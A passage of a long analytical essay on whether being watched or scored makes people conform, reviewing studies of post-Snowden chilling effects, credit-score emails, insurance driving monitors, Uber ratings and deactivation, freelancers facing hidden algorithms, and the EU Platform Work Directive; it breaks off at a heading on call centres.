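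Marthews and Tucker found that people outside the United States also searched less for terms that might cause trouble with a friend, which fits deterrence less well. Tucker gave "eating disorder" as an example of a personally sensitive search. A Brazilian or French user had little reason to fear that the US government would punish them for that. Perhaps they worried that the information would leak, or disliked someone seeing it.

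Neither study tested the most distinctive part of Penney's theory, that people replace what they avoid with more conventional behaviour. Views of the most popular Wikipedia articles did not change significantly, but these articles drew about 25 million views a month. Even if every lost reader of a terrorism article had turned to one of them, the increase would have been too small to notice.

### What people say and what they do

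Survey respondents can report their motives, which can't be learned from page views. In November 2013, the American writers' organisation PEN reported that 28% of members who answered its survey had censored themselves because of the disclosures. Writers may be more exposed than most people, and worried members may have been more likely to reply.

Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026), in *Silence and Noise*, surveyed 390 social media users and interviewed 20 people about what they privately believed and what they expressed in public. The survey covered six topics, including politics, health and religion. Users with larger audiences were less likely to share their opinions, as were those who posted rarely or felt less supported. When users did share their opinions, they often adjusted them towards what they saw as their group's norm.

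Penney's theory predicts that adjustment, but the survey can't show that being watched caused it. People with unpopular opinions may stay quiet because they feel unsupported, even if they aren't worried about surveillance. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of how their posts differed from their beliefs, and they mostly had other users in mind as their audience. They could respond differently to being watched by an employer or government.

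People's predictions of their own behaviour are even weaker evidence. When Penney asked his raters how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, the average answer was 2.62 out of 5. This was higher than their ratings for expecting trouble or deleting their browsing history, but below the midpoint of the scale. The question also reminds people of the monitoring, which they may forget about while browsing at home.

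*How we browse* (2021) recorded people's browsing for two weeks and tested whether it changed between the first and second week, on the theory that awareness of being observed would fade. Activity didn't shift noticeably, and only 2 of 31 participants said they had altered their behaviour. But the participants were volunteers who had agreed to be recorded by researchers with no power over them. The study also had no period without observation for comparison, so anyone who held back for the whole fortnight would have looked unaffected.

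Commercial tracking could in principle help to separate the two theories, because advertising companies don't usually threaten people with punishment. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) argues that such tracking may still have a chilling effect, citing the view of Germany's constitutional court that not knowing how others will use personal information can be enough to cause one. This is a legal argument about likely effects, and it needs behavioural evidence. The Google study provides only indirect evidence because, although it concerned a commercial service, the news was that the government could see the data.

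### When the watcher can take away a visa

Foreigners living in the United States can face a much more specific threat. Hendrix said in the interview that someone might speak in support of Palestinians and then have officials come to their door to take away their visa. Penney added that immigration agents had told protesters they were in a database, and argued that such a threat can work even if no mass database exists.

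All four of Penney's factors are present when officials screen a visa holder's social media. The government is watching a particular person, has great power over them and may not say which posts count against them. If software reads the posts first, officials can screen far more of them, and the visa holder has to guess how it will classify a joke or a shared photograph. The chilling effect is probably stronger than it was among Wikipedia readers, who had no particular reason to think anyone was interested in them.

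Marthews and Tucker argue in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017) that a police car beside the road signals more interest in a driver than a mass data programme does. They add that physical surveillance was expensive, and even East Germany kept files on only a little more than a third of its people. Automated screening removes much of the cost while still allowing officials to single people out.

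However, a strong chill among visa holders wouldn't show that Penney is right about conformity, because the fear of losing the right to stay is ordinary deterrence. Other changes in their behaviour would be more informative. Deterrence is enough to explain the change if they delete only political posts. But if they also start posting more of what they think Americans approve of, or if their friends who are citizens say less too, something closer to Penney's theory probably explains the change.

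### From being watched to being scored

Nearly all of this evidence concerns monitoring. Wikipedia readers received no score and could not check whether their reading had been acceptable. The finding that people sometimes give up lawful behaviour without any announced penalty should also apply to ratings that depend on monitoring, at least when the behaviour is as easy to give up as reading an article. The same amount of worry may have less effect on a driver who would lose income by turning down night shifts to protect a rating.

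Whether a score chills more than monitoring alone depends on what people can learn from it. Penney's theory relies on uncertainty. Publishing the formula and showing people their scores removes some of that uncertainty, so the theory would predict less chilling of behaviours the formula doesn't list. A secret formula adds uncertainty, so the theory would predict more. If chilling works through deterrence, either kind of score could chill more than monitoring alone if people believe it makes a penalty more likely.

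The short life of the Snowden effect may also be a poor guide to how long ratings would chill behaviour. News of surveillance faded, but a rating after every shift keeps reminding workers that they are being watched. They might stay cautious for longer, or they might relax once they learn that most of their conduct doesn't affect the score.

Whether chilling makes people more alike depends on who holds back, and Penney's page-view data can't show this because they don't identify individuals. A 20% fall in reading about terrorism could mean that everyone cut back a little or that a few people stopped altogether.

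## Complying with a known rule: credit scores and monitored driving

Wikipedia readers in 2013 could not find out which articles, if any, would count against them. Borrowers and insured drivers know much more, because lenders and insurers tell them which kinds of conduct help or hurt a score, while keeping the exact formulas secret. A better score can also save them money. Credit and driving are therefore good settings for studying compliance and whether scoring has any effect beyond it.

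### What the two scores reward

Companies search the records of thousands of people for patterns that predict failure to repay, then use those patterns to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate (Kiviat, 2019, *Credit Scoring in the United States*). The most widely used American score is FICO, from the Fair Isaac Corporation. Payment history makes up 35% of it and the length of a person's credit history 15% (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019, *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*). The rest depends on how much the person owes, the mix of credit they use and their recent applications. Nobody can build a payment history without borrowing, so the score favours people who borrow and repay over people who never borrow.

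Motor insurers score driving through a device that plugs into the car or, more often now, an app on the driver's phone. According to *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025), the app typically records a driver for three to six months, counting things like speeding, hard braking, rapid acceleration and handling the phone. The insurer then prices the next policy, usually at a discount, though very risky drivers may pay more. Nearly one in five American drivers had enrolled in such a scheme by 2023.

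Credit and driving scores reward good conduct only up to a limit. A borrower who always pays on time can't improve on that, and neither can a driver who never brakes hard. If people with the worst records respond to the scores, their behavior will become more like everyone else's, even if they care only about the money.

### Telling borrowers that they can see their score

In June 2015 Sallie Mae, an American student lender, began showing customers their FICO scores on its website. Homonoff and colleagues used the launch to run an experiment on 406,994 borrowers, whose average age was 25. Sallie Mae chose about nine in ten of them at random and emailed them each quarter to say that an updated score was available. The others received no emails but could see their scores if they logged in. To protect privacy, the score appeared on a web page rather than in the email, along with two reasons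 for it, such as a short credit history or an overdue account.

A year later, 17.5% of the borrowers who got no emails had recently been at least 30 days late on an account. Among those who got emails, the rate was 0.7 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 4%. Their FICO scores averaged about 0.7 points higher than the control group's mean of 676.

That average includes a great many people whom the emails never reached. Fewer than half opened even one in the first year, and the emails raised the share who looked at their score by only 8.1 percentage points. If the emails worked only by getting people to look, these extra viewers must account for the whole gain. The unrounded gain was about two-thirds of a point, so the gain for each extra viewer was

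0.667 / 0.081 ≈ 8.2 points

The smaller figure is the effect a lender could expect from emailing everybody. The larger one estimates the effect of looking on people who look only because of an email, and may not apply to those who would have looked anyway.

The same division implies that looking at the score cut a borrower's chance of a late payment by 9 percentage points, or roughly half. That is a large effect for viewing a score online. Some borrowers may have seen an email from their lender, remembered a bill and paid it without logging in. If so, both of the larger estimates are too high. Homonoff and colleagues found no sign that continued reminders mattered. They had stopped emailing 37,393 borrowers after three quarters, and a year later this group's late payments and scores were not significantly different from those of borrowers who still got emails. One explanation is that people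 made a single lasting change, such as setting up automatic payments. But the first few emails could still have worked as reminders.

The effect on late payments peaked after 12 to 15 months and was no longer statistically significant at two years, though the gain in scores mostly lasted.

The response was concentrated among borrowers who started with scores between 600 and 638. Their rate of late payment fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 points in the other nine tenths of the sample. They may have improved most because they had late payments that they could still put right. At the start, 55% of borrowers in the bottom fifth of scores had late payments, compared with 3% of the rest, who therefore had little room to improve. Late payers at the very bottom often had debts more than 90 days overdue, which are harder to put right. The pattern also fits the cutoff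 model, in which people just short of a threshold make the effort to reach it, since many mortgage lenders require a score of at least 620. But that explanation is less simple because it assumes these young borrowers knew about the threshold, and there is no evidence that they did.

Borrowers became slightly more alike. The variance of a yes-or-no behaviour is p(1 − p), where *p* is the share of people who do it, so when late payment fell from 17.5% to 16.8%, the variance fell by about 3%. This happened because a few late payers joined the majority who already paid on time.

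### Taking out a credit card

Paying on time saves people late fees whether or not anyone scores them, so it can't show that a score has changed how people want to live. Opening a credit card is a better test, because a longer credit history raises the score and someone might take out a card mainly to build one.

The emails raised the share of borrowers with at least one revolving account by 0.3 percentage points, from 76%. A revolving account, usually a credit card, lets the holder keep borrowing up to a limit. In an earlier draft of the paper, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2018) reported this result in the abstract and estimated a rise of 3.6 percentage points among people who looked at their credit score because of the emails.

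The 2019 version gives the result much less prominence. The rise in account-holding was no longer significant once Homonoff and colleagues corrected for having tested many outcomes, since some will look significant by chance. The falls in late payment and the gains in scores remained significant after the same correction. The share of their available credit that borrowers used did not change significantly.

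Even if the rise was real, the motive is unclear. Young people might apply for a card to improve their score, or because they learn that their score is better than they feared and now expect approval.

### When a bad record disappears

American credit agencies eventually delete the flag that marks a past bankruptcy, which raises the person's score even if their behavior hasn't changed. Homonoff and colleagues cite two studies that put the gain at 10 to 15 FICO points, slightly more than their own estimate for borrowers led to look at their scores. One of the two studies also found that, for people with scores between 600 and 700, a 10-point rise is associated with an interest rate on new credit cards about a third of a percentage point lower.

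A higher score therefore doesn't by itself show better conduct, so the direct figures on late payment are better evidence than the 8.2 points. The gain from a deleted flag also doesn't show whether people become less careful with money once lenders can no longer see their past. Testing that would usefully complement the email experiment, because people who were careful only because of the record should become less careful when it is deleted.

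### Driving more carefully while the device is in the car

Motor insurance does offer a version of that test, because the monitoring stops. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied more than a million customers of a large American insurer in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months. The insurer told them it tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, but not exactly how these affected the discount. The device beeped when it recorded behaviour that would count against the driver.

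Customers who accepted monitoring made fewer claims than those who refused. This could have been because monitoring made them drive better or because careful drivers were more willing to be monitored. The insurer had no claims data from before people joined, so Jin and Vasserman looked at what happened when the device came out. They calculated

(monitored drivers' claims after − during monitoring) − (the same change among unmonitored drivers)

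Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all customers, such as a general fall in accidents. The remaining difference was 0.009 claims per driver per half-year, so claims were 23% lower during monitoring than after it. Since drivers had the device for only 142 days on average, Jin and Vasserman estimated that a full six months of monitoring would have cut claims by 29.5%, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 30%.

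During the first six months, monitored drivers averaged 0.014 fewer claims than unmonitored drivers with similar characteristics. Changes in how they drove account for 0.009 of that gap, or 64%, and the rest reflects differences between the people who signed up and those who didn't. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore have overstated the effect of monitoring by more than half.

Claims are a good outcome to measure because the device did not score them, so drivers could not fake a lower accident rate by learning what the software rewarded. Jin and Vasserman also used only liability claims, which involve other people and are therefore harder to hide. However, they counted claims per half-year rather than per mile. Since the device also penalised high mileage and night driving, some of the improvement may have come from people driving less, which is closer to withdrawal than to better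 driving.

The estimate also applies only to volunteers. Jin and Vasserman caution that people who refuse monitoring may be less able to change how they drive. Refusal was common. Using their model, they estimate that the average customer would have needed to gain $93 to accept the device, and riskier drivers disliked it more.

The improvement didn't last. Claims rose once monitoring ended, and in later periods they followed the same trend as other customers' claims. A separate test, based on drivers' earlier speeding violations, showed no sign that monitoring had taught them to drive more safely. But the discount continued at later renewals, so drivers had already secured most of the reward when they stopped making the effort.

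Monitored drivers still differed widely in how safely they drove, even though they had all faced the same incentive. In the six months after monitoring ended, the fifth of drivers with the best scores made 60% fewer claims than unmonitored customers, while the fifth with the worst scores made 40% more.

### Separating the score from the recording

Jin and Vasserman couldn't tell whether people drove better for the money or because they were being recorded. Ebert and colleagues got closer to an answer by recording everyone. They recruited drivers across the United States through social media, recorded their driving with a phone app for six weeks, and then randomly assigned 1,449 of them to four groups for twelve weeks. The control group was recorded but received no feedback. The other three groups got weekly text messages about their driving and could earn up to $100 for driving safely. One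 of these groups got standard feedback modelled on insurers' schemes. The other two also had a weekly goal for one behaviour, chosen by the researchers in one group and by the drivers in the other.

The table compares the control group with the standard feedback group during the twelve weeks and in the six weeks afterwards, when the messages and rewards had stopped.

| Behaviour | Recorded only, during | Feedback and money, during | Recorded only, after | Feedback and money, after |
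|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding, minutes per hour | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.7 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 9.3 |
| Handling the phone, minutes per hour | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

Across the three feedback groups, speeding fell by 11–13% relative to the control group, hard braking by 16–21% and rapid acceleration by 16–25%. The goals made no significant difference. Since the control group was recorded too, recording alone can't explain these reductions. Recording may still have had some effect, but there was no unrecorded period to compare with. About half of the control group agreed that the programme had helped them drive more safely, although they had received no feedback.

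The gains mostly held for six weeks after the money stopped, which seems to conflict with the insurance study. Six weeks may be too short for a new habit to fade. Or perhaps drivers stayed careful because the app was still recording them, whereas Jin and Vasserman's drivers had unplugged the device. Researchers could test these explanations with a follow-up without recording, but they would need another source of data, such as insurance claims.

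Drivers did not put down their phones, even though phone use counted towards the reward. Only 24% said they had tried to use their phones less in the first week, compared with 41–47% who said they had tried to improve each of the other behaviours. This fits Holmström and Milgrom's argument about tasks that compete for attention, except that here every task was scored and drivers worked on the easier ones.

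### Peer comparison against money

The most direct test of conformity in this setting is an experiment that looked only at phone use while driving. Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, randomly assigned 2,020 customers of the insurer Progressive to six groups for seven weeks. Phone use didn't affect these customers' insurance rating at the time, so the researchers could control the incentive.

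One group got a weekly message comparing their phone use with that of similar drivers. Those who used their phones more than the median driver learned that most customers used theirs less. The message alone had no detectable effect, though it should have changed their behaviour if people move towards what they believe is normal. A reward of up to $50, paid at the end to people who received no weekly feedback, also had no detectable effect. When Delgado and colleagues combined the message and the reward, phone use fell by 15% relative to the control group. Paying the money weekly, and presenting it as something drivers could lose, reduced phone use by up to 21%.

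A simple account based on money doesn't fit these results any better than one based on conformity. People may forget a distant reward until a weekly message reminds them of it. They may also care about being worse than average only when something depends on it. *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving* (2024), which tested 1,653 Progressive customers over ten weeks, found that some reductions in phone use can continue after the programme ends.

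Peer information was no more effective in the FICO experiment. For the first three quarters, some borrowers received emails saying that many of their peers were "building strong financial futures". They were no more likely than other emailed borrowers to look at their scores or pay on time. However, the message was vague and gave no figures for what peers did.

### Zhima Credit and the trouble with surveying users

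Zhima Credit is a private credit score in China run by Ant Financial, the company behind the Alipay payment app. It is separate from the government's city schemes. Fu, Chen and Sánchez-Ancochea explain in *The Role of Digital Credit in Building Trust* that the score runs from 350 to 950 and estimates how likely a user is to keep agreements. It draws on payments, investments, public records and data from businesses that use the score. Overdue payments lower it, and inactivity may too. Beyond loans, a good score can let someone rent a bicycle or a flat without a deposit.

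In the winter of 2018–19, Fu and colleagues sent 30,000 questionnaires to users and got 1,411 replies (4.7%). Only 151 respondents had used Zhima to rent a home without a deposit. On a 100-point scale, these renters rated their trust in the rental industry about 11 points higher than similar users who hadn't.

The comparison has selection problems at several stages. People who like Zhima may have been more willing to answer, trusting people may have been more willing to try a deposit-free rental, and renters needed a good enough score to qualify. Fu and colleagues matched the two groups on characteristics such as age, income and education, but they acknowledge that this can't account for things they didn't measure, such as past experiences with landlords. More importantly for conformity, they asked about trust and satisfaction, and users may be pleased to keep their deposit without having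 changed how they behave.

### Corrected mistakes, ordinary incentives or a new way of life

Much of this evidence could be explained without conformity. The emails corrected some borrowers' mistaken beliefs about their own scores. In a survey a year into the FICO experiment, 51.5% of the control group correctly placed their score within a broad range, and the emails raised this share by 7.1 percentage points, partly by reducing overestimates. They did not improve people's knowledge of which habits help a score, which was already good. Homonoff and colleagues roughly estimate that better knowledge of one's own score explains between a quarter and a half of the fall in late payments. Only 3,511 borrowers answered the survey, so the estimate is tentative.

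Ordinary incentives explain the drivers' behavior better than corrected beliefs about their own driving. Their claims went back up after the device was removed. If it had mainly taught them that they were worse drivers than they thought, they should have kept driving carefully.

In *Seeing like a market* (2017), the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy argue that markets have learned to see people through scores and "are teaching us to see ourselves in that way, too". They call the advantage a person gets from good scores "übercapital". It carries over into other parts of life, as when a landlord takes a credit report as a sign of good character. People also come to regard their scores as deserved, so a low one feels like a moral failing as well as an expense. In Bernheim and Exley's terms, this would be a change in people's tastes and not only in their beliefs about what benefits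 them.

Their earlier article, *Classification situations* (2013), describes how this might feel to borrowers. Some feel crushed by debt, while others feel pressure both to take on certain loans and to pay them off. *Playing the credit score game* (Kear, 2017) gives an ethnographic example of people learning to "make themselves up" for scoring algorithms, including by turning informal financial dealings into data that can affect a score. Besides paying their bills on time, these people rearrange their financial lives so that lenders can assess them.

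Fourcade and Healy do not predict that everyone will become alike. Scores let lenders divide borrowers into finer groups and charge each a different price, so people could pursue the same ideal while their circumstances grow further apart. Companies also don't always want customers to reach the ideal; Fourcade and Healy point out that some firms pay well for lists of people with gambling problems.

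The experiments count against the idea that showing someone a score quickly changes their values, but they can't rule out a slower process. Such a process would have longer to work with credit scores, which lenders use for most of a borrower's life, than with driving monitors, which insurers remove after a few months. Everyone in the FICO experiment already had a credit score, including the control group. Three-quarters of the control group held a revolving account after a year, and among those surveyed, over 90% recognised nearly every habit listed as good or bad for credit. If decades of scoring had already taught Americans to live as good credit risks, both groups would have learned to do so before the experiment began. Testing that would require a comparison with people who grew up without credit scores, or with people whose scores had stopped mattering.

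## Avoiding bad marks: customer ratings on work platforms

On a work platform, which is an app or website that matches customers with workers for short jobs, a worker's score starts with customers' opinions. Customers differ on what deserves five stars, whereas a lender applies one formula to every borrower. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their “Digital Boss”* (2022), Uber, the odd-job service TaskRabbit and the freelance marketplace Upwork feed these ratings into algorithms that determine how visible workers are to customers, whether they qualify for incentives and whether they can keep working.

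### From stars to a closed account

*Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) describes how Uber's driver ratings worked in Chicago in early 2017. Passengers could give a driver one to five stars after each trip, and did so about 30% of the time. Uber averaged the driver's last 500 ratings and showed the result to the driver and to each new passenger before pickup. If both this average and the average of the last 50 ratings fell too low, Uber began a process that could end with closing the driver's account.

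| Step | Both averages below | Minimum number of rated trips |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 4.6 | 25 since the first trip |
| Second warning | 4.5 | 25 since the first warning |
| Temporary closure | 4.4 | 25 since the second warning |
| Third warning, after a course and reopening | 4.4 | 25 since reopening |
| Permanent closure | 4.4 | 25 since the third warning |

Drivers in Chicago at that time therefore received only a warning if their average was below 4.6, which the Real Life essay gave as the deactivation point. Drivers below 4.6 made 7.4% of the trips, and those below 4.4 made 1.3%.

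### How a capped scale rewards blandness

Suppose a platform closes accounts that average below 4.6 stars. A worker who gets one star on one job in ten and five stars on the rest averages exactly 4.6 (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1). The table compares this worker with two others. The last column shows each worker's chance of being below 4.6 after 25 ratings, assuming the ratings are independent.

| Ratings the worker tends to get | Long-run average | Chance of being below 4.6 after 25 ratings |
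|---|---|---|
| 90% five stars, 10% one star | 4.60 | 46% |
| 92% five stars, 8% one star | 4.68 | 32% |
| 80% five stars, 20% four stars | 4.80 | 0.6% |

The third worker fully pleases fewer customers than the other two but is by far the safest. Ratings stop at five stars, so an outstanding job can score no higher than one that was merely fine. But after a one-star job, a worker needs nine five-star jobs to bring the average back up to 4.6.

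This gives workers a reason to avoid anything that might offend. The third worker might be a driver who could turn all those four-star ratings into fives by chatting to passengers, but a few passengers would hate it and give one star. Chatting would raise the driver's average only if it offended fewer than one passenger in 20.

If silence is the safest choice for every driver, drivers will become more alike. But as in the cutoff model, one more bad rating does little harm to a driver well above the threshold, so that driver can risk chatting, unless a higher average also brings more work.

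New workers have the most reason to be careful, because luck plays a larger part in their scores. Athey and colleagues estimate that differences between drivers account for only about 5% of the variation in individual ratings. Differences between passengers, some of whom are simply harsher, account for 30%. If Uber matches passengers with drivers more or less at random, these estimates imply that the share of the variation in drivers' averages that reflects real differences between drivers is

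0.046 / (0.046 + 0.964/n)

where *n* is the number of ratings and 0.964 is the variation from everything else. The share is 96% after 500 ratings but only 54% after 25, when a driver can first get a warning.

### What ratings did to Uber drivers' driving

The Uber app also records speed, braking and phone movements, so Athey and colleagues could check whether ratings changed how people drove. Passengers gave higher ratings when drivers braked and accelerated gently, left their phones alone and kept to a steady, intermediate speed. On speed, customer ratings partly reward drivers for staying close to a middle value, which should make drivers more alike.

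According to Stanford's *How Uber steers its drivers toward better performance* (2025), a summary of the final study of about 6.9 million rides, drivers improved substantially after just one warning and stayed better even after Uber told them they were out of danger. In the 2019 draft, however, the effects on driving look modest. A first warning led to a lasting reduction in phone handling of about 0.04 standard deviations. Hard braking did not change significantly, and it was slightly more common than before once the warning had lapsed.

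Ratings rose too, and the last warning before permanent closure raised them more than twice as much as the first. Athey and colleagues suggest that drivers may also have become friendlier or cleaned their cars, which the app couldn't record. But Uber sent warnings after a run of bad ratings, and some of those runs were bad luck, so ratings would probably have risen somewhat anyway. This is less of a problem for the phone data, because phone handling did not itself trigger the warnings.

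A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence, although it tested feedback on driving data rather than star ratings. Uber gave some drivers a dashboard that showed how they had driven on individual trips, while a control group kept getting a simpler weekly report. The worst tenth of drivers improved most. By the draft paper's estimates, access to the dashboard closed about 5% of the gap between them and everyone else, so the feedback made drivers slightly more alike. The effect was stronger in San Francisco than in Chicago, and there was no sign of it in New York.

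Closing drivers' accounts also reduces the variation in driving, without changing how any individual drives. The drivers Uber removed for low ratings drove significantly worse than average, according to the phone data.

Drivers also adapted to individual passengers. If a passenger's other trips were one standard deviation faster than usual, a driver went about a third of a standard deviation faster for that passenger than for others on similar trips. In the morning rush hour, the difference was about half a standard deviation. Route details that the comparison missed may explain some of this. But the pattern suggests that a worker rated by hundreds of customers may try to give each one what they seem to want, which makes the worker's conduct less uniform from job to job.

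### Protecting a rating by other means

Service workers have long had to manage the feelings they show to customers, which sociologists call emotional labour, but they also had ways to stop. Cameron and Rahman (2022), in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, cite older studies of shop clerks who dropped the pleasantries when queues grew too long, and of call-centre staff who hung up on rude callers in ways that managers couldn't track. Dropping the pleasantries is riskier for a driver whose passenger is about to give a rating.

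Cameron spent three years as a worker and customer on a ride-hailing platform, and Rahman spent four years doing the same on a freelance site. They also interviewed workers and customers and read forums and company material. They found workers were most able to protect their ratings before a job began. Some drivers cancelled on passengers who seemed rude, and some freelancers demanded five stars as a condition of taking the work.

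During a job, some freelancers offered a discount for a high rating, or dropped a project that was going badly and gave up the pay. Afterwards, workers could do little except dispute the rating or give the customer a low one in return. Staying alert for this long wore them out.

Some freelancers also gamed their ratings by asking trusted clients to split one project into several contracts, each with its own rating. A freelancer with nine five-star jobs and one one-star job averages 4.6, but could raise that to 4.71 by having one of the good jobs split into five contracts, without doing any of the work differently.

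Turning away rude passengers is closer to withdrawal, but fear of bad ratings can also make drivers less choosy. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research across a dozen countries in which drivers said they accepted rides that felt unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Ratings can therefore push drivers in opposite directions, but these reports don't show which reaction is more common.

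### Why almost everyone has five stars

*Reputation dependent pricing strategy* (2021), citing Athey and colleagues, reports that nearly 90% of Uber trips in Chicago in early 2017 had five stars. High ratings are common online, and they tend to rise. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had increased over time in five online marketplaces.

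In *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), an earlier version of their paper, Filippas and colleagues estimated that greater customer satisfaction explained some of the rise in ratings in one marketplace, but that at least 35–45% of it came from customers applying lower standards.

One explanation for rating inflation is that customers are reluctant to harm the person they are rating. If most people give five stars, future customers will read four as a complaint, so a kind customer who was merely content gives five. This raises the average and makes a four look even worse. When one marketplace introduced a new feedback system, customers were candid while their answers were private, but ratings began to inflate once the answers became public.

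Conformity is clearest here among customers, whose ratings put nearly all workers close to five stars, though the workers themselves may differ as much as ever. Rating inflation makes a fixed cutoff easier to clear, but it leaves workers exposed to customers who still use four stars to mean "good." Under a 4.6 cutoff, a worker who got four stars on every job would lose their account.

A different rating scale can help. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) reports a test in which a large online labour market added a question answered with phrases, skewed towards the positive. The answers distinguished better between workers and did not inflate during the test. When the same platform had earlier introduced a new numeric scale, ratings rose by about 0.3 points over a similar period. If customers can choose between several degrees of praise, they can reward excellent work without marking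 down good work, which is difficult on a five-star scale once five is the norm.

### Guessing at a hidden score

The freelance site that Rahman studied responded to inflated ratings by switching to an algorithm that it did not explain. Gaskell, in *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, explains that the original score was fairly transparent. It combined clients' ratings of each project and gave more weight to projects worth more money. Nearly everyone had close to five stars, so the site could not use the score to tell freelancers apart. Far fewer freelancers got top scores under the new algorithm.

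Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, studied how freelancers coped, using more than three years of interviews, archival records and observation as a registered user. In a summary for Marxist Sociology, he writes that some freelancers' scores fell at the end of a project although they couldn't see that anything had gone wrong, while others' scores rose or stayed the same. Even the most successful freelancers couldn't work out the rules, and nobody could appeal.

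Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others limited their activity on the site. Their response depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the site for work and whether their scores had fallen before. In Gaskell's account, highly rated freelancers who relied on the site tended to experiment after their scores dropped, but limited their activity if their scores had never dropped and they wanted to protect them.

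The division was not always clear. Rahman's summary describes freelancers who relied on the site trying, after their scores dropped, to persuade clients to deal with them outside it, even though the site could suspend them for this. Those who relied on it less looked for other sources of work.

Neither response is clearly conformity. Freelancers who experiment are trying to comply with a rule they can't see. As in the model of guessed ideals, this makes them more alike only if they guess similarly. Rahman found that a theory that seemed to work for one freelancer often failed for another. In his dissertation, *Invisible cages* (2019), he calls their behaviour "superstitious reactivity", because they could never verify whether their actions affected their scores.

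Freelancers who avoid legitimate projects for fear of a bad mark show something closer to a chilling effect, while those who take clients elsewhere are withdrawing from the platform. Holding back could still make freelancers more alike if they all kept only the same kind of safe project. Interviews can't establish whether that happened, but a researcher with the site's records could compare how much freelancers' prices, projects and messages to clients varied before and after the formula disappeared.

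### What customers gain and workers lose

The best evidence that customers benefit comes from comparing UberX, Uber's main service, with taxis. Chicago's taxi drivers had to take a two-week course and pass an exam, while UberX drivers needed only a licence, registration, insurance and an online background check. UberX drivers still sped less, braked suddenly less often and made more convenient pickups, but taxi drivers used their phones less and took quicker routes.

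In the 2019 draft, the team concluded that UberX drivers were better overall than taxi drivers, by 0.16 standard deviations. *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, the published version, describes the two groups as comparable. The groups also differed in ways other than ratings, such as how they were paid, so the comparison can't show how much of UberX's quality came from ratings. Chandar, a member of the team, was an Uber employee when they completed the draft.

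Easier entry also benefits people who want to drive. The harm falls on those who lose their accounts, sometimes by mistake. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures cover deactivations for any reason, not just low ratings, and people who have lost an account may be more willing to answer such a survey.

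Platforms could probably reduce this downside without losing much of the benefit. Very few drivers in Chicago were close to losing their accounts, so Athey and colleagues think the warnings worked mostly as reminders rather than because drivers risked losing them. The dashboard also helped the worst drivers without adding a new threat.

These results don't show that Uber could drop the threat of deactivation, since every warning mentioned it. In the phone-use experiment by Delgado and colleagues, comparing drivers with their peers had no detectable effect until money was at stake. But a platform could keep the threat and have a person check each case before closing an account. In Chicago, 2,690 drivers fell below 4.4 at some point over several months, and only some of them would have faced closure, so the number of checks seems manageable.

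### The European Union's rules on automated ratings

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, allows only a human to suspend or fire a worker and requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems evaluate their performance, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Workers also gain the right to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems and may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

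Most of the EU's roughly 43 million platform workers can't yet rely on these rules. A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which were due by 2 December 2026, and all but four member states missed the deadline, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Germany and Denmark had not published draft legislation, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

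In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo because its system cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. If a rider avoided a lawful strike to protect that access, that would be a clear example of a chilling effect.

The directive's provisions described here don't ban customer ratings or cutoffs. Telling workers how the system judges them should relieve some of the anxiety Rahman found, but it could also make them behave more alike, since they would no longer be acting on different guesses. The ban on emotional data would stop a platform from using software to score a driver's mood, but a passenger could still take off a star because the driver didn't smile.

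## Performing for the monitor: surveillance at work

A driver loses a star for not smiling only if a passenger notices, but employers can now use software to detect such lapses. In 2026 Burger King announced Patty, an AI chatbot in cashiers' headsets that tracks whether they say "please" and "thank you", according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. Amazon tracks many of its warehouse workers through handheld scanners, badge swipes and workstation software.

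*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites two American surveys from 2024 on how common workplace monitoring is. In one, about 90% of firms said they monitored their workers. About 72% monitored the speed of work, 55% the content of communications and 15% workers' location. In the other, 68% of workers reported at least one form of electronic surveillance, most often cameras. The workers' figure may be lower because some don't know they are monitored, and because a firm counts as monitoring even if it records only part of its staff.

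Many employers record their workers without scoring them. Researchers have mostly compared monitored workers with unmonitored ones, so they know more about the effects of monitoring than the effects of ratings.

### Scoring every call in British call centres

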